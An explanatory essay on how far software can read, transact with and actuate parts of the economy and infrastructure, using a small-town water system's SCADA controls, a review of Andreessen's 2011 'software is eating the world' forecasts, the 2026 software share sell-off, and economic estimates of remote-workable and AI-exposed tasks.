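# How Much of the Economy and Infrastructure Software Can Reach

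## What it means for software to reach something

Software reaches a thing when a program can get information from it or change it without a person acting where the change happens. A bank transfer usually fits this definition, as does a pump that starts when a computer twenty miles away sends a command, but digging a trench does not. Most activity in commerce, finance, government and infrastructure falls somewhere between, because it consists of several steps and programs can carry out only some of them. How much of an activity programs can carry out matters for automation and for the security of utilities, where an unauthorized person may send a command.

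A small town's water supply illustrates most of this. It might have two wells, a pump house, a storage tank on a hill and a drum of chlorine solution, all looked after by one or two people. Their jobs include reading the tank level, ordering more chlorine, starting a pump remotely, and replacing a worn seal on that pump.

### Interfaces, APIs and cloud services

To act on another system, a program needs a software interface, which is any point at which it can read from that system or send commands to it. A website is one such interface. A program can order chlorine on a supplier's web page by filling in the same boxes and clicking the same button as a person would, though a redesign of the page may break the program. Many companies therefore also publish an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that one program can make of another. A request for chlorine might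 carry an account number, product code, quantity and delivery date, and the supplier's program would send back an order number or an error.

Many APIs belong to cloud services, which are computers or applications that a provider runs and customers use over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five essential characteristics of such services. One is self-service, which means a customer can obtain server time or storage automatically, "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". Another is metering, which lets the provider bill for use without anyone checking it.

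Software can have physical effects by drawing on work people did earlier. When a program rents a server, a physical machine starts work for a new customer without anyone plugging anything in, because the provider's staff installed a large pool of machines beforehand. Similarly, software alone can run the town's chlorine dosing pump for days, until the drum is empty.

### From a command to a moving pump

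Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. When OT runs an industrial or utility process, engineers call it an industrial control system (ICS). NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* explains OT using the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again.

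In the town, the sensor sits at the bottom of the tank and measures the depth of water above it. One small utility reported in the trade magazine TPO (2013) that its home-built system could detect a change of less than an eighth of an inch in a 15-foot tank, and that the module and radio sending the readings together drew under 10 watts. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Suppose the town's PLC starts the pump when the tank falls to 12 feet and stops it at 14, all night while the staff sleep. NIST calls this closed-loop control because the output (water pumped) feeds back into the input (the level). A pump on a plain timer would be open-loop, running on its settings regardless of the tank's level. In manual mode, people control everything.

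Closed loops can have large physical effects. Cincinnati's sewer district fitted one large sewer outfall with gates that move automatically in response to flow and level sensors, some far downstream. The gates hold storm water in the sewer until the system has room to carry it to the treatment plant. The district estimates that this cut the outfall's discharges by 557 million gallons a year, or 61 percent, according to *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024), a US Environmental Protection Agency brochure on wastewater equipment.

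A PLC usually controls one site. To monitor and control many sites from one place, utilities use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A central server polls the PLCs at set intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and can send them new set points. The operator works through a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows tank levels and pump status and has buttons for changing them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) arranges these parts by the Purdue model, a standard scheme of levels, which puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, HMIs and SCADA at level 2, and systems for running the whole site, such as scheduling, at level 3.

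In outline, a remote start begins when an operator at home presses "start" on a phone. The SCADA server sends a message over a cellular link to the PLC in the pump house. The PLC's program checks the conditions its designer set, such as a minimum water level in the well, and if they are met, closes the switch that feeds the motor. A flow meter detects moving water, the reading travels back to the server, and the pump's symbol on the screen changes color. No one needs to act after pressing "start", and a program could do that step too.

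Small towns use these systems too. Of 179 projects of this kind that a federal-state loan fund for wastewater supported between 2013 and 2023, EPA found that almost half were in communities of 10,000 people or fewer. The figure covers only projects the fund supported, so it doesn't show what share of towns have such systems. Some towns have gone on to cloud control, in which servers run by the equipment's maker or operator send it commands. A supplier's case study in Wastewater Digest describes the City of Tehama running its wells this way. Staff can operate the system remotely, and if the cloud connection fails, the equipment on site keeps running on preprogrammed settings.

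### Read, transact, actuate

Software's reach has three grades. Software reads when it gets information, such as the level of a town's water tank. It transacts when it changes a legal or financial record, for example by ordering chlorine, and it actuates when it moves or switches something physical, as when it starts a pump. Replacing the pump's seal falls outside all three grades, because no command the town's software can send will install a new one.

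Errors tend to do more harm and become harder to reverse as software moves from reading to transacting to actuating. A mistaken reading of the tank leaves the tank as it was. A mistaken order for chlorine changes who owes what to whom, but the same sort of tool that placed the order can usually remedy it with another record, such as a cancellation, credit note or refund, though the supplier may charge for this or refuse. Physical effects can be harder to undo. One command can stop a pump that another command started, but no command can put back the water that overflowed the tank or repair a motor that ran dry. NIST traces many of the differences between OT and ordinary computing to the fact that OT logic "has a direct effect on the physical world", and names risk to human life and damage to the environment among the results. Control loops also leave less time to catch an error, because they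 cycle in anything from milliseconds to minutes, while an order for chlorine may sit overnight before anybody loads a truck.

This is only a tendency. Sending the town's reserves to a fraudster is much worse than running a pump ten minutes too long. Reading can also do lasting harm, since nobody can recall a leaked customer file. It can even have physical results indirectly, since NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes false information that leads operators to take the wrong action. And an actuating command may be subject to limits that software cannot change. If an electrician has wired the chlorine pump to get power only while the well pump runs, no message from the SCADA server can make it add chlorine when the well pump is off.

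### Connected, exposed, open to strangers

That a program can start the pump leaves open whose program. Three conditions are relevant here, and people often run them together.

Equipment is connected when its operator or maker can reach it over a network. It is exposed when it answers requests from anyone on the public internet. It is open to strangers when its owner chooses to let anyone who signs up use it.

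A large power station almost has to be connected. NIST explains that its control system must communicate with the grid's SCADA system so that the station's output matches what the transmission and distribution networks need. That traffic can run over private links behind firewalls, so it doesn't require the station to be exposed. Members of the public also can't open an account and control the generators. An online shop meets all three conditions because its owner can change prices from home, its site has to accept requests from any browser, and any visitor can register and buy.

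Even at the shop, though, the conditions hold only for some functions. A stranger can read the price list and place an order, but only the owner can edit the prices. Cloud providers also use identical technology for services that differ in who may use them. Mell and Grance define a public cloud as open to the general public and a private cloud as reserved for a single organization.

Exposure is often accidental, which is the main reason to distinguish it from openness. *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024), a fact sheet by EPA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers operator screens that anyone on the internet can reach. If such a screen is unprotected, an outsider can view maps of the pipe network, event logs and security settings, and can change how the plant runs. Intruders did so in 2024 and forced utilities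 back to manual operation. Aqua Talk (2025), a blog for Colorado's public water systems, reported in July that state staff had warned four systems about a potential vulnerability of this kind. Some of the control units involved date from the 1990s, and many people had assumed that hackers would not bother with equipment that old.

Those utilities had not meant to let the public control their pumps. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 68,000 OT devices worldwide that responded to connections from the public internet. Some were probably decoys, and few if any of the owners can have meant them for public use. A PLC can be at risk without being exposed itself, because an exposed operator screen can send it commands.

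The remedies that EPA and CISA recommend also show that exposure comes in degrees. Disconnecting the screen ends it. An allowlist, which admits only named network addresses, nearly ends it while letting the town's operator keep access. With a strong password, anyone can still load the login page, but most visitors get no further. So the town's software can reach a pump that other software cannot, though one careless installation could expose the pump to other software too. An estimate of how much software can reach is ambiguous unless it specifies whose software, and with whose permission.

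### Deciding and doing by hand

A required human step is a point in a process where a person must act before the process can continue. The person may need to make a decision or do physical work.

American drinking water has a clear case of a required decision. Under EPA's *Operator Certification Guidelines Implementation Guidance* (2000), states must require certification for all operating staff who make process-control decisions that affect public health, and a certified operator must be available on each shift. EPA withholds 20 percent of a state's federal drinking-water grant if the state has no certification program. Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental agency, describes the job as making or implementing process-control decisions, or "taking or directing actions" that follow from them, so an operator could direct the work by phone where the state allows it. Collecting water samples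 requires someone on site, but that person needs no certificate under EPA's guidelines, although a state may require one.

People can loosen a rule that requires a human decision. In a sense the town already has, since the certified operator picks the set points and the PLC then starts and stops the pump thousands of times without further approval. A need for physical work is harder to remove, because that takes either a machine that can do the job or equipment redesigned so that the job disappears. How far software reaches therefore depends mainly on how much physical work still requires people.

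Software can order chlorine, but people still have to receive it and get it into the process. A program can read the drum's gauge (the utility in TPO had fitted one to its 40-gallon drum), work out the days remaining and place an order, if the supplier accepts orders online and the town lets a program spend its money. For the delivery, *Chemical Delivery Inspection Form*, from the Massachusetts environmental agency MassDEP, has spaces for the name of the person who received the load and the tank it goes into, and a list of items to check against the shipper's papers. At one North Carolina plant, the utility CFPUA requires an operator to check the load in before the driver removes numbered seals while plant staff watch. Mission Communications' *SCADA Upgrade Brings Big Results for Small Utility* is an advertisement for remote pump control, so the vendor has every reason to play down the remaining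 work, yet it reports that staff visit the site once a day to add treatment chemicals.

Software can order chlorine for a town, but it can keep the town's water chlorinated only until the drum runs out. Whether an activity counts as reachable therefore depends on where one decides it ends, and anyone estimating the reachable share of a whole economy has to make that choice thousands of times.

The tank reading is simpler, and the town's software can complete it, though a person at the tank notices more than the sensor does. EPA's *Preventive Maintenance for Small Public Water Systems Using Ground Water* (2018), a task list for systems about the size of this one, includes recording the level daily and checking for wet ground and erosion around the tank, which are signs of overflow. Software can also complete the remote start if the pump has power and works.

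The remaining task is looking after the seal. EPA tells operators to "look, listen, and feel" for odd sights, sounds and vibrations at the pumps, and to check that seals are intact and nothing is running hot. Sensors can take over some of the looking and listening. Software could detect that the pump is running longer to move the same water, order a new seal, book a mechanic and stop the motor. That single repair would involve reading, transacting and actuating, but the mechanic would still have to open the pump and change the part. Software does make such trips rarer. Lahlou's *System Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* described in 2002 an "electronic circuit-rider", an idea EPA was then evaluating, in which one qualified operator watches several small systems from a single computer and drives only to the ones with a problem.

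During the repair, the town's remote control of the pump becomes a hazard, because someone could start it from a phone while the mechanic's fingers are inside. EPA warns operators to make sure that equipment under repair cannot start by accident. The standard protection is to cut the motor's power at a disconnect switch and padlock the switch in the off position, so that a start command has no effect. PLCs often have a key switch as well, and NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position except during reprogramming, which is meant to keep anyone from changing the program over the network. If the mechanic leaves without removing the padlock and restoring power, the operator cannot start the pump from home, and the town gets no water from that well until someone returns to the pump house.

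## The 2011 claim that software would take over every industry

The best-known claim about how far software would spread appeared in the Wall Street Journal in August 2011. Marc Andreessen (2011), a venture capitalist who had co-founded the browser company Netscape, argued in *Why Software Is Eating the World* that software companies were "poised to take over large swathes of the economy". Critics saw a bubble in the valuations of companies such as Facebook and Twitter, and he replied that these companies would justify their valuations by taking business from older ones.

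The essay is more careful than its title, which people often quote as if it covered everything. Andreessen told companies in every industry to expect a software revolution. He thought it would mainly help existing firms in industries with a lot of physical work, such as oil and gas. Elsewhere, he expected start-ups to enter and challenge existing firms.

### What he predicted, and why

Andreessen argued that software could take over industries in 2011 because the online market had grown enormously and the cost of entering it had fallen sharply. By his count, over two billion people used broadband that year, up from perhaps 50 million a decade earlier, and he expected smartphones to bring in many more soon. In 2000, customers of Loudcloud, a cloud company run by his business partner Ben Horowitz, paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic internet application. In 2011 the same application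 cost about $1,500 a month on Amazon's servers. A start-up could therefore rent its computers and sell worldwide without first building much or training many people.

Rented servers made start-ups cheap to launch, but established firms could rent them at the same price. Andreessen relied on examples to argue that start-ups would beat those firms. His main example was the bookseller Borders, which handed its online sales to Amazon in 2001 because it thought them unimportant, and which was going out of business as he wrote.

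He wrote that software had already largely taken over books, video, music, photography and telephony, and was taking over recruitment. In cars, retail logistics, oil exploration, farming, finance and defense, he described software running more and more of the work. He expected health care and education to be next. He conceded that both had long resisted change, and offered little evidence that this was about to end, other than his own firm's backing of start-ups in them.

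Andreessen also had a financial interest in the argument. He disclosed that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare, and that he personally held a stake in LinkedIn. He later used Groupon, Skype, Zynga and LinkedIn as examples of software's success.

### The smartphone forecast

Only one of Andreessen's forecasts has both a number and a date. He expected at least five billion people to own smartphones within ten years, by August 2021. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2023* (2023), from GSMA, the trade body of the world's mobile operators, put ownership at 4.3 billion at the end of 2022. That was still 700 million short, sixteen months after the deadline. The gap may have been wider, because GSMA later lowered its count of people using mobile internet in 2022, from 4.6 billion in the 2023 report to 4.38 billion in *The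 State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

According to Newsbeast's *Mobile internet* (2026), a Greek news report on the latest GSMA edition, 4.6 billion people went online with their own smartphone at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out people who own a smartphone but don't use mobile internet, who numbered 350 million in 2022. If that group is about the same size today, ownership is just under five billion, more than four years after the predicted date. Further growth may be slow. GSMA (2026) warned in September that rising memory prices were pushing up the cost of entry-level phones, which by the end of 2025 already cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of an average month's income.

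Andreessen also expected a global economy that was "fully digitally wired". IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that 76 percent of people use the internet in 2026. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. This shortfall only slightly weakens his argument about markets, since a start-up in 2021 still had billions of potential customers, but it matters more if "the world" in his title is taken literally.

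### Industry by industry

Andreessen's other forecasts are harder to assess because he never defined disruption. He expected many more industries to be disrupted within ten years, with new Silicon Valley companies doing the disrupting "in more cases than not". *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, concluded that software had taken over retail, video, music and telecommunications as predicted. The article names one company for each industry (Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and Skype) but gives no market shares. Skype is a weak example because Microsoft had shut it down nine months earlier.

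The verdicts below are judgments about whether the change Andreessen described happened and whether the firms he backed brought it about.

| Industry | Claim in 2011 | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Amazon had beaten Borders, and books themselves were turning into software | Borders closed its last stores a month later. Readers still buy more printed books than e-books | Right about the seller, early about the book |
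| Video | Netflix had beaten Blockbuster and now threatened cable companies | Streaming became a normal way to watch at home, and the old studios started their own services | Right |
| Music | iTunes, Spotify and Pandora dominated, and record labels merely supplied them | Spotify grew. Pandora faded, and SiriusXM bought it in 2019. Labels kept their rights to recordings | Right about distribution |
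| Telephony | Skype was the fastest-growing telecom company | Many calls moved to apps, but Microsoft closed Skype in 2025 | Right about calls, wrong about Skype |
| Games and marketing | Zynga and Groupon were growing at great speed | Take-Two, an established games publisher, bought Zynga in 2022. Groupon lost most of its market value | Wrong about both firms |
| Recruitment | LinkedIn could eat a $400 billion industry | Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and it became a standard tool for recruiters | Partly right |
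| Retail and delivery | Walmart and FedEx used software to win | Both remain giants, though most American retail sales still happen in stores | Right |
| Cars | Software ran the car, and driverless cars were coming | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive nearly all cars | Right about the car, slow on the driver |
| Energy and farming | Software guided oil exploration and seed choice, and in oil would mostly help existing firms | The large oil companies still lead | Right for oil, too vague to score for farming |
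| Finance | Practically every transaction ran in software, even buying coffee | PayPal and Square grew alongside the banks | Overstated then (many people paid cash), closer now |
| Health and education | Start-ups would transform both | Hospitals and schools bought a great deal of software and kept their patients and pupils | Not borne out |
| Defense | Software increasingly ran intelligence and weapons | Drones became central to the war in Ukraine, while established contractors still lead in the US | Right about software |

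Of the four winners in which Andreessen or his firm held a stake, only LinkedIn kept its position. He had picked several of his examples because they were the fastest-growing companies in their fields that year, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether they would last. Skype's investors did well even though the company later failed, because Microsoft had agreed to buy it for $8.5 billion before the essay appeared.

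### Three readings of the claim

"Software is eating the world" can mean that software companies displace incumbents, that every firm comes to run on software, or that a program from outside a firm can carry out the industry's actions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Technology companies displaced some incumbents. *10 Years on, Software is Still Hungry* (Association for Advancing Automation, 2021) notes that none of the Fortune 10, the ten American companies with the most revenue, was a technology company in 2011. By 2021 the list included Amazon, Apple and Alphabet. But Walmart ranked first in both years, and four of the ten in 2021 were health-care companies (CVS, UnitedHealth, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen). All four were established long before the essay, in an industry that was supposed to be ripe for start-ups.

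The evidence for adoption is much stronger. According to CIO Dive (2021), the research firm Gartner estimated that companies worldwide spent $269 billion on enterprise software in 2011 and expected nearly $600 billion for 2021. A Gartner analyst told CIO Dive that every company was now software intensive. Much of Andreessen's evidence from the physical economy, including Walmart's logistics, airline pricing and the computers in a car, also shows adoption, with existing businesses using software to do what they already did.

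Outside reach is the reading closest to the previous section's definition of reach, and software adoption is weak evidence of it. Andreessen described FedEx as "a software network that happens to have trucks, planes and distribution hubs attached". That may be a fair description when the question is who runs FedEx's business well, but reach depends on whether outside software can control the physical operations. A customer's program can request a pickup, pay for it and follow the parcel, so it can read and transact. It cannot redirect the driver or sort the packages, even though FedEx's own software helps to plan that work.

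The same gap appears in most of his physical examples. An oil company can use a supercomputer to choose where to drill without giving outside programs access to the rig. A water utility that takes its operator screens off the public internet keeps all its automation but becomes harder for outside code to reach.

More generally, a firm's use of software does not show how much of its work software can do. If nearly every firm now runs on software, that includes both Spotify, where a program can deliver the whole product, and a nursing home, where it can do little more than keep records and send bills.

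Companies still have to adopt software before they can open their systems to customers. A warehouse that keeps its stock records on paper cannot offer an API, but one with a stock database can open part of it to customers if its owner chooses. Amazon went further and opened its cloud to almost any paying customer. Spending on software is therefore decent evidence of what owners could open, but poor evidence of what they have opened.

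Software came to deliver the entire product in industries where that product was information. Blockbuster's customers had to carry a disc home, while Netflix sends the film itself, with nothing for anyone to handle. Music, photographs and phone calls changed in the same way. Software companies often displaced the incumbents as this happened, but the change didn't depend on it. Banks kept their place in finance even though programs now move the money. Displacement also occurred without full delivery by software, as when Amazon displaced Borders, since printed books still have to be shipped to readers.

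### The software share sell-off of 2026

In February 2026, tools that the AI company Anthropic released for legal and other office work led investors to doubt that software companies themselves were safe. Reinicke, in *Anthropic's move into legal is sinking data services stocks*, reported a one-day fall of $285 billion across software, financial services and asset management shares. That same week, Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) put the loss among the stocks in one software fund at almost $1 trillion over seven days. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription over the internet.

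Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, found that share prices fell roughly 20 to 40 percent at many leading software firms, although most had reported growing revenue and earnings that met or beat forecasts. Investors were lowering their expectations for profits years ahead.

Lichtenberg describes three fears that Morgan Stanley analysts identified behind the selling. If AI lets a customer employ half as many people, the customer needs half as many subscriptions. Customers might also use AI to write their own programs instead of buying them. Or they might give instructions to a single AI model that works across all their data and tools, so that the separate applications and the companies selling them matter less.

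The replies concerned whether vendors could defend their income. Morgan Stanley thought the market was underrating established vendors' ability to sell AI themselves. In The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan called it an "illogical leap" to conclude from a productivity tool that every company would write and maintain its own critical systems. Steven Sinofsky of Andreessen Horowitz argued that the world needs far more software. His firm invests heavily in the sector, so it again had an interest in the answer. But the strategist Michael O'Rourke told Fortune that he did not think the fall was an overreaction.

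Software share prices have since moved toward the optimists' view, though unevenly. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported in October that the S&P 500 software and services index had recovered from a fall of more than 26 percent between late January and April. By November, when chip shares were slumping, *Software Company Shares Survive AI Decline* (Herbert, 2026), an Arabic-language article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, described software shares as slightly down on the year but holding up better than chip shares. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had gained 89 percent, while Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58 percent.

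None of these price movements measures software's reach. If a company replaces its Salesforce customer database with one written by an AI, Salesforce loses a subscription, but software still updates the same customer records. In the case of the halved workforce, software does more of the work while its maker earns less, so a share price can fall because reach has grown. A recovery in the price may mean only that the old vendors have kept their customers.

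Generative AI could extend software's reach in office work. Morgan Stanley's analysts observed that it can interpret emails, presentations and spoken conversation, which they said make up over 80 percent of the information organizations hold. Previously, a person had to read or listen to this material and type the relevant parts into a program. Where AI can do this reliably, a person no longer has to. The analysts estimated that this could add $400 billion to the enterprise software market by 2028, but that figure measures sales and does not show how much of this work software could take over.

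## Estimates of how much work and output software can reach

Economists have not directly measured the share of the economy that software can reach. They have measured related things, including the jobs people could do from home, the tasks AI could speed up and the output of digital industries, with results ranging from 2.5 percent to more than half. Some of that range reflects disagreement about what software can do, but much of it comes from how researchers calculate their totals.

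### Why the weights matter

Any such share is a weighted average. Divide the economy into activities, and for each one let r be the part that software can reach, from 0 to 1, and let w be the activity's weight. The share is then

R = sum(w × r) / sum(w)

In a hypothetical economy that consists only of office work and heating, software can reach 90 percent of the office work and 30 percent of the heating. Office work accounts for 60 percent of wages and 20 percent of energy use, and heating accounts for the rest. Weighted by wages, software reaches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66 percent of this economy. Weighted by energy use, it reaches 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42 percent. The two estimates differ by 24 percentage points even though they assume the same software capabilities.

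Wages are a sensible weight for estimating how many people's work might change, but energy would be better for estimating how much harm an intruder could do to a city in January. R in this economy stays between 30 and 90 percent, the values for its two activities, whatever the weight. Real activities range from nearly 0 percent for digging a trench to nearly 100 percent for many bank transfers, so the choice of weight could change a real economy's share much more.

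### Steps and whole processes

The value of r is ambiguous when an activity has several steps. Suppose that filling an order takes ten steps, and that software can do each step without a person 95 percent of the time. Measured by steps, software handles 95 percent of the work, but it completes an order on its own only if it handles all ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of orders need a person for at least one step.

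The 60 percent figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If the same 5 percent of orders fail at every step, 95 percent of orders go through untouched. If each of the ten steps stops a different 5 percent, only half do. In practice some orders, such as those with a wrong address, probably fail at more than one step, so 60 percent may be somewhat too low.

If an order takes ten steps and one always needs a person, software can handle 90 percent of the steps but can't complete any orders on its own. In the town's chlorine supply, that step is receiving the drum.

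An employer deciding how many staff to keep mostly needs to know what share of steps software can do, but judging whether a process could run unattended, or whether an intruder could complete a theft from a keyboard, requires the share of whole runs that software can finish. Research on AI and jobs usually averages over tasks, which is closer to counting steps. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that this may wrongly assume each task adds to output separately, when tasks often form chains or bottlenecks. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that the tasks left to people can become more valuable once software does the rest, so two occupations with the same average can fare very differently.

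### Jobs that people could do from home

The best-known estimate dates from the start of the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes almost 1,000 occupations, largely from surveys of workers. They listed fifteen conditions that rule out working from home, such as spending most of the day walking or wearing protective equipment, and excluded any occupation that met at least one. The remaining occupations, which they counted as possible to do at home, made up 37 percent of US jobs and paid 46 percent of wages. In San Jose, they made up 51 percent of jobs and paid 66 percent of wages.

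Dingel and Neiman called 37 percent an upper bound because their conditions don't account for factors that make working from home difficult but not impossible. For instance, they counted 98 percent of teachers as able to work from home, and leaving teachers out would lower the total by about six percentage points. They also cautioned against reading the figure as a share of output, since people may be less productive at home and many jobs done at home depend on jobs that people must do on site.

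The estimate has a real basis as a proxy for software's reach. People who can do their whole job from home do practically all of it through a computer or phone, so the job needs no physical work on site. But it may still need a person's judgment. Dingel and Neiman put 97 percent of legal jobs in the home category, and a judge who hears a case by video still has to decide it, while the software only transmits the decision to the court record.

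The estimate also errs in the other direction. One of the fifteen conditions rules out jobs in which controlling machines and processes is very important, but much of that work is switching that a PLC or SCADA system could do. This has little effect on the count of whole jobs. The condition ruled out 5 percent of jobs, but nearly all of them also failed another condition, so very few jobs consist of switching alone. Many jobs include some switching, though, and a test that passes or fails whole occupations doesn't count it.

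The condition about working directly with the public is a bigger problem. It alone excluded almost 9 percent of jobs, although software already serves the public in some of them. The conditions excluded travel agents and ticket clerks, although travelers have booked online for decades. They also included childcare workers and couriers. When the two economists instead judged each occupation by hand, they reversed all four of these results, and the overall share was slightly lower.

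Surveys of where people actually work are a separate measure. Dingel and Neiman cite a 2018 survey in which fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, and another in which nearly half of respondents were working from home in the first week of April 2020. The surveys used different methods, but that can't explain all of such a large increase. Employers had changed their rules within weeks, while office software was much the same as in 2018.

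Estimates of remote work also depend on how it is defined and measured. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as fully remote only if they worked all their hours remotely. Its interviewers used to mention the pandemic when introducing the questions, and the Council of Economic Advisers warned in *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy* (2025) that dropping this mention may have changed who answers yes. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (2026), Hansen, Lambert and colleagues instead used a language model to classify nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries. They found that the shift to remote work has lasted, but they counted any job that allows at least one remote day a week, which can include jobs that require physical work on site for the other four days.

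An essay from the research group Epoch AI estimates what fraction of tasks people can do remotely, then calculates how much the economy would grow if software did them all. The economy doubles in the most cautious scenario and grows more than tenfold in the one the author considers more likely. These results depend on how well remote work can substitute for on-site work, which is the bottleneck problem at the scale of a whole economy. They also assume that software can supply the judgment those tasks require.

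### Tasks that AI could speed up

Task-based studies examine the individual tasks that make up jobs. In the most influential one, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 both rated the tasks. Economists call a task that passes this test "exposed", which is unrelated to equipment being exposed on the internet. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), the study found that 80 percent of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10 percent of tasks are exposed.

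GPT-4 rated a language model alone as enough for 13.5 percent of tasks, and as enough for another 41.4 percent if it had additional software or could interpret images. Eloundou and colleagues gave the second group half credit. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tested how much that choice matters by varying the credit from none to full. It used ratings of the same kind of tasks from seven newer models, which were supplied with recent news and research. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above one half.

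| Credit for tasks that need more software or vision | GPT-4's ratings | Newer models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| One half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With GPT-4's ratings held fixed, the count rises from about 4 percent of workers to about 57 percent. Counts based on the newer models' ratings vary less because those models put between 12 and 24 percent of tasks in the disputed class, far fewer than GPT-4 did.

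Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit to give. That seems right for a forecast of what AI might do once someone builds the missing software. But much of the question of what software can reach today is factual, such as whether a hospital's records system has an interface that a program can use. A survey of such systems could replace the half credit with actual figures, but these estimates aren't based on one. They also assume an AI with no connection to physical sensors or actuators, so they provide very little evidence about how much physical equipment software could operate.

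Software can also halve the time a task takes without being able to do the whole task. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who may write a report much faster with AI but still has to read the images and sign the report. By contrast, a model that could only produce text saved little time on reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an AI agent, a model that can use other software to carry out several steps, can finish the job if it has access to both systems.

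They therefore asked how much of each task a person could hand over to an agent. Two models from Anthropic rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks, and the researchers weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. They estimated that 35.2 percent of the world's task time is in tasks that people could hand over at least in part, and 2.5 percent is in tasks they could hand over completely. The second figure is much smaller because it excludes any task with even one step that needs a person. Counting only the portion of each task that the agent could take on gives 29.5 percent. Full handover was most likely for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes, although the models estimated those durations too.

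The ratings also record the obstacles to software doing each task. Among plant and machine operators, physical work affects 86 percent of the task weight. In office jobs the most common obstacle is access, meaning that a task depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. It affects 64 to 74 percent of the task weight, depending on the group. So the limit for much office work is whether the owner gives the software access, which a better model would not change.

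The same ratings give 48.7 percent in high-income countries and 22.5 percent in low-income ones. Each task has the same rating in every country, so the gap reflects the mix of jobs, with more farming and manual work in poorer countries. But the tasks describe American jobs, and a smallholder's work in a poor country may be very different from an American farm job.

The decimal places overstate how precise these figures are. Using only one of the two models gives 35.3 percent, and using only the other gives 51.4 percent. The headline figure is close to the lower one because the researchers used the stricter rating whenever the models disagreed. A group of people led by one of the two authors rated 300 of the tasks and exactly matched the combined rating 71 percent of the time.

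Records of what people do with AI don't need such ratings, but they cover only actual use. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) started from 1.9 million queries to Anthropic's Claude in one week of August 2025, but rejected the share of queries linked to a job as a measure of how much of that job AI could do. Usage is also concentrated in a small share of tasks. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of the tasks they matched had enough Claude traffic to register.

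### Output, and work that has no worker

Estimates based on jobs leave out work that software has already taken over completely. The town's PLC starts the pump thousands of times, but nobody earns a wage for it, so that work has zero weight. O*NET doesn't include this work either, because it describes what workers do.

This can even make the measured share fall as automation advances. In the example economy of office work and heating, suppose employers hand half of the office work to software, all of it from the reachable part, and stop paying people to do it. Of every $100 in original wages, $70 remain. Office work accounts for $30 of that, $24 of it reachable, and heating for $40, $12 of it reachable. The share by wages drops from 66 to 51 percent, even though software does more than before.

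Weighting by output would avoid the problem, since water counts as output no matter who or what starts the pump. The nearest official attempt was the digital economy satellite account of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes satellite accounts as a way to analyze a slice of the economy that spans several industries, using methods consistent with the official statistics. BEA's *Digital Economy* infographic put the digital economy at $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0 percent of US GDP, with 8.9 million jobs.

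BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) counts computer and network infrastructure, online retail and wholesale trade, paid digital services such as cloud computing, and the budgets of federal agencies that support all this. These are mostly the industries that make and sell digital things. The total includes output that depends on manual work, such as servers that people build and online wholesale orders that people load onto trucks. Online wholesale trade alone is 16 percent of the total. A water utility's automatic control of its pumps is left out because the utility sells water. The 10 percent is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what software can reach.

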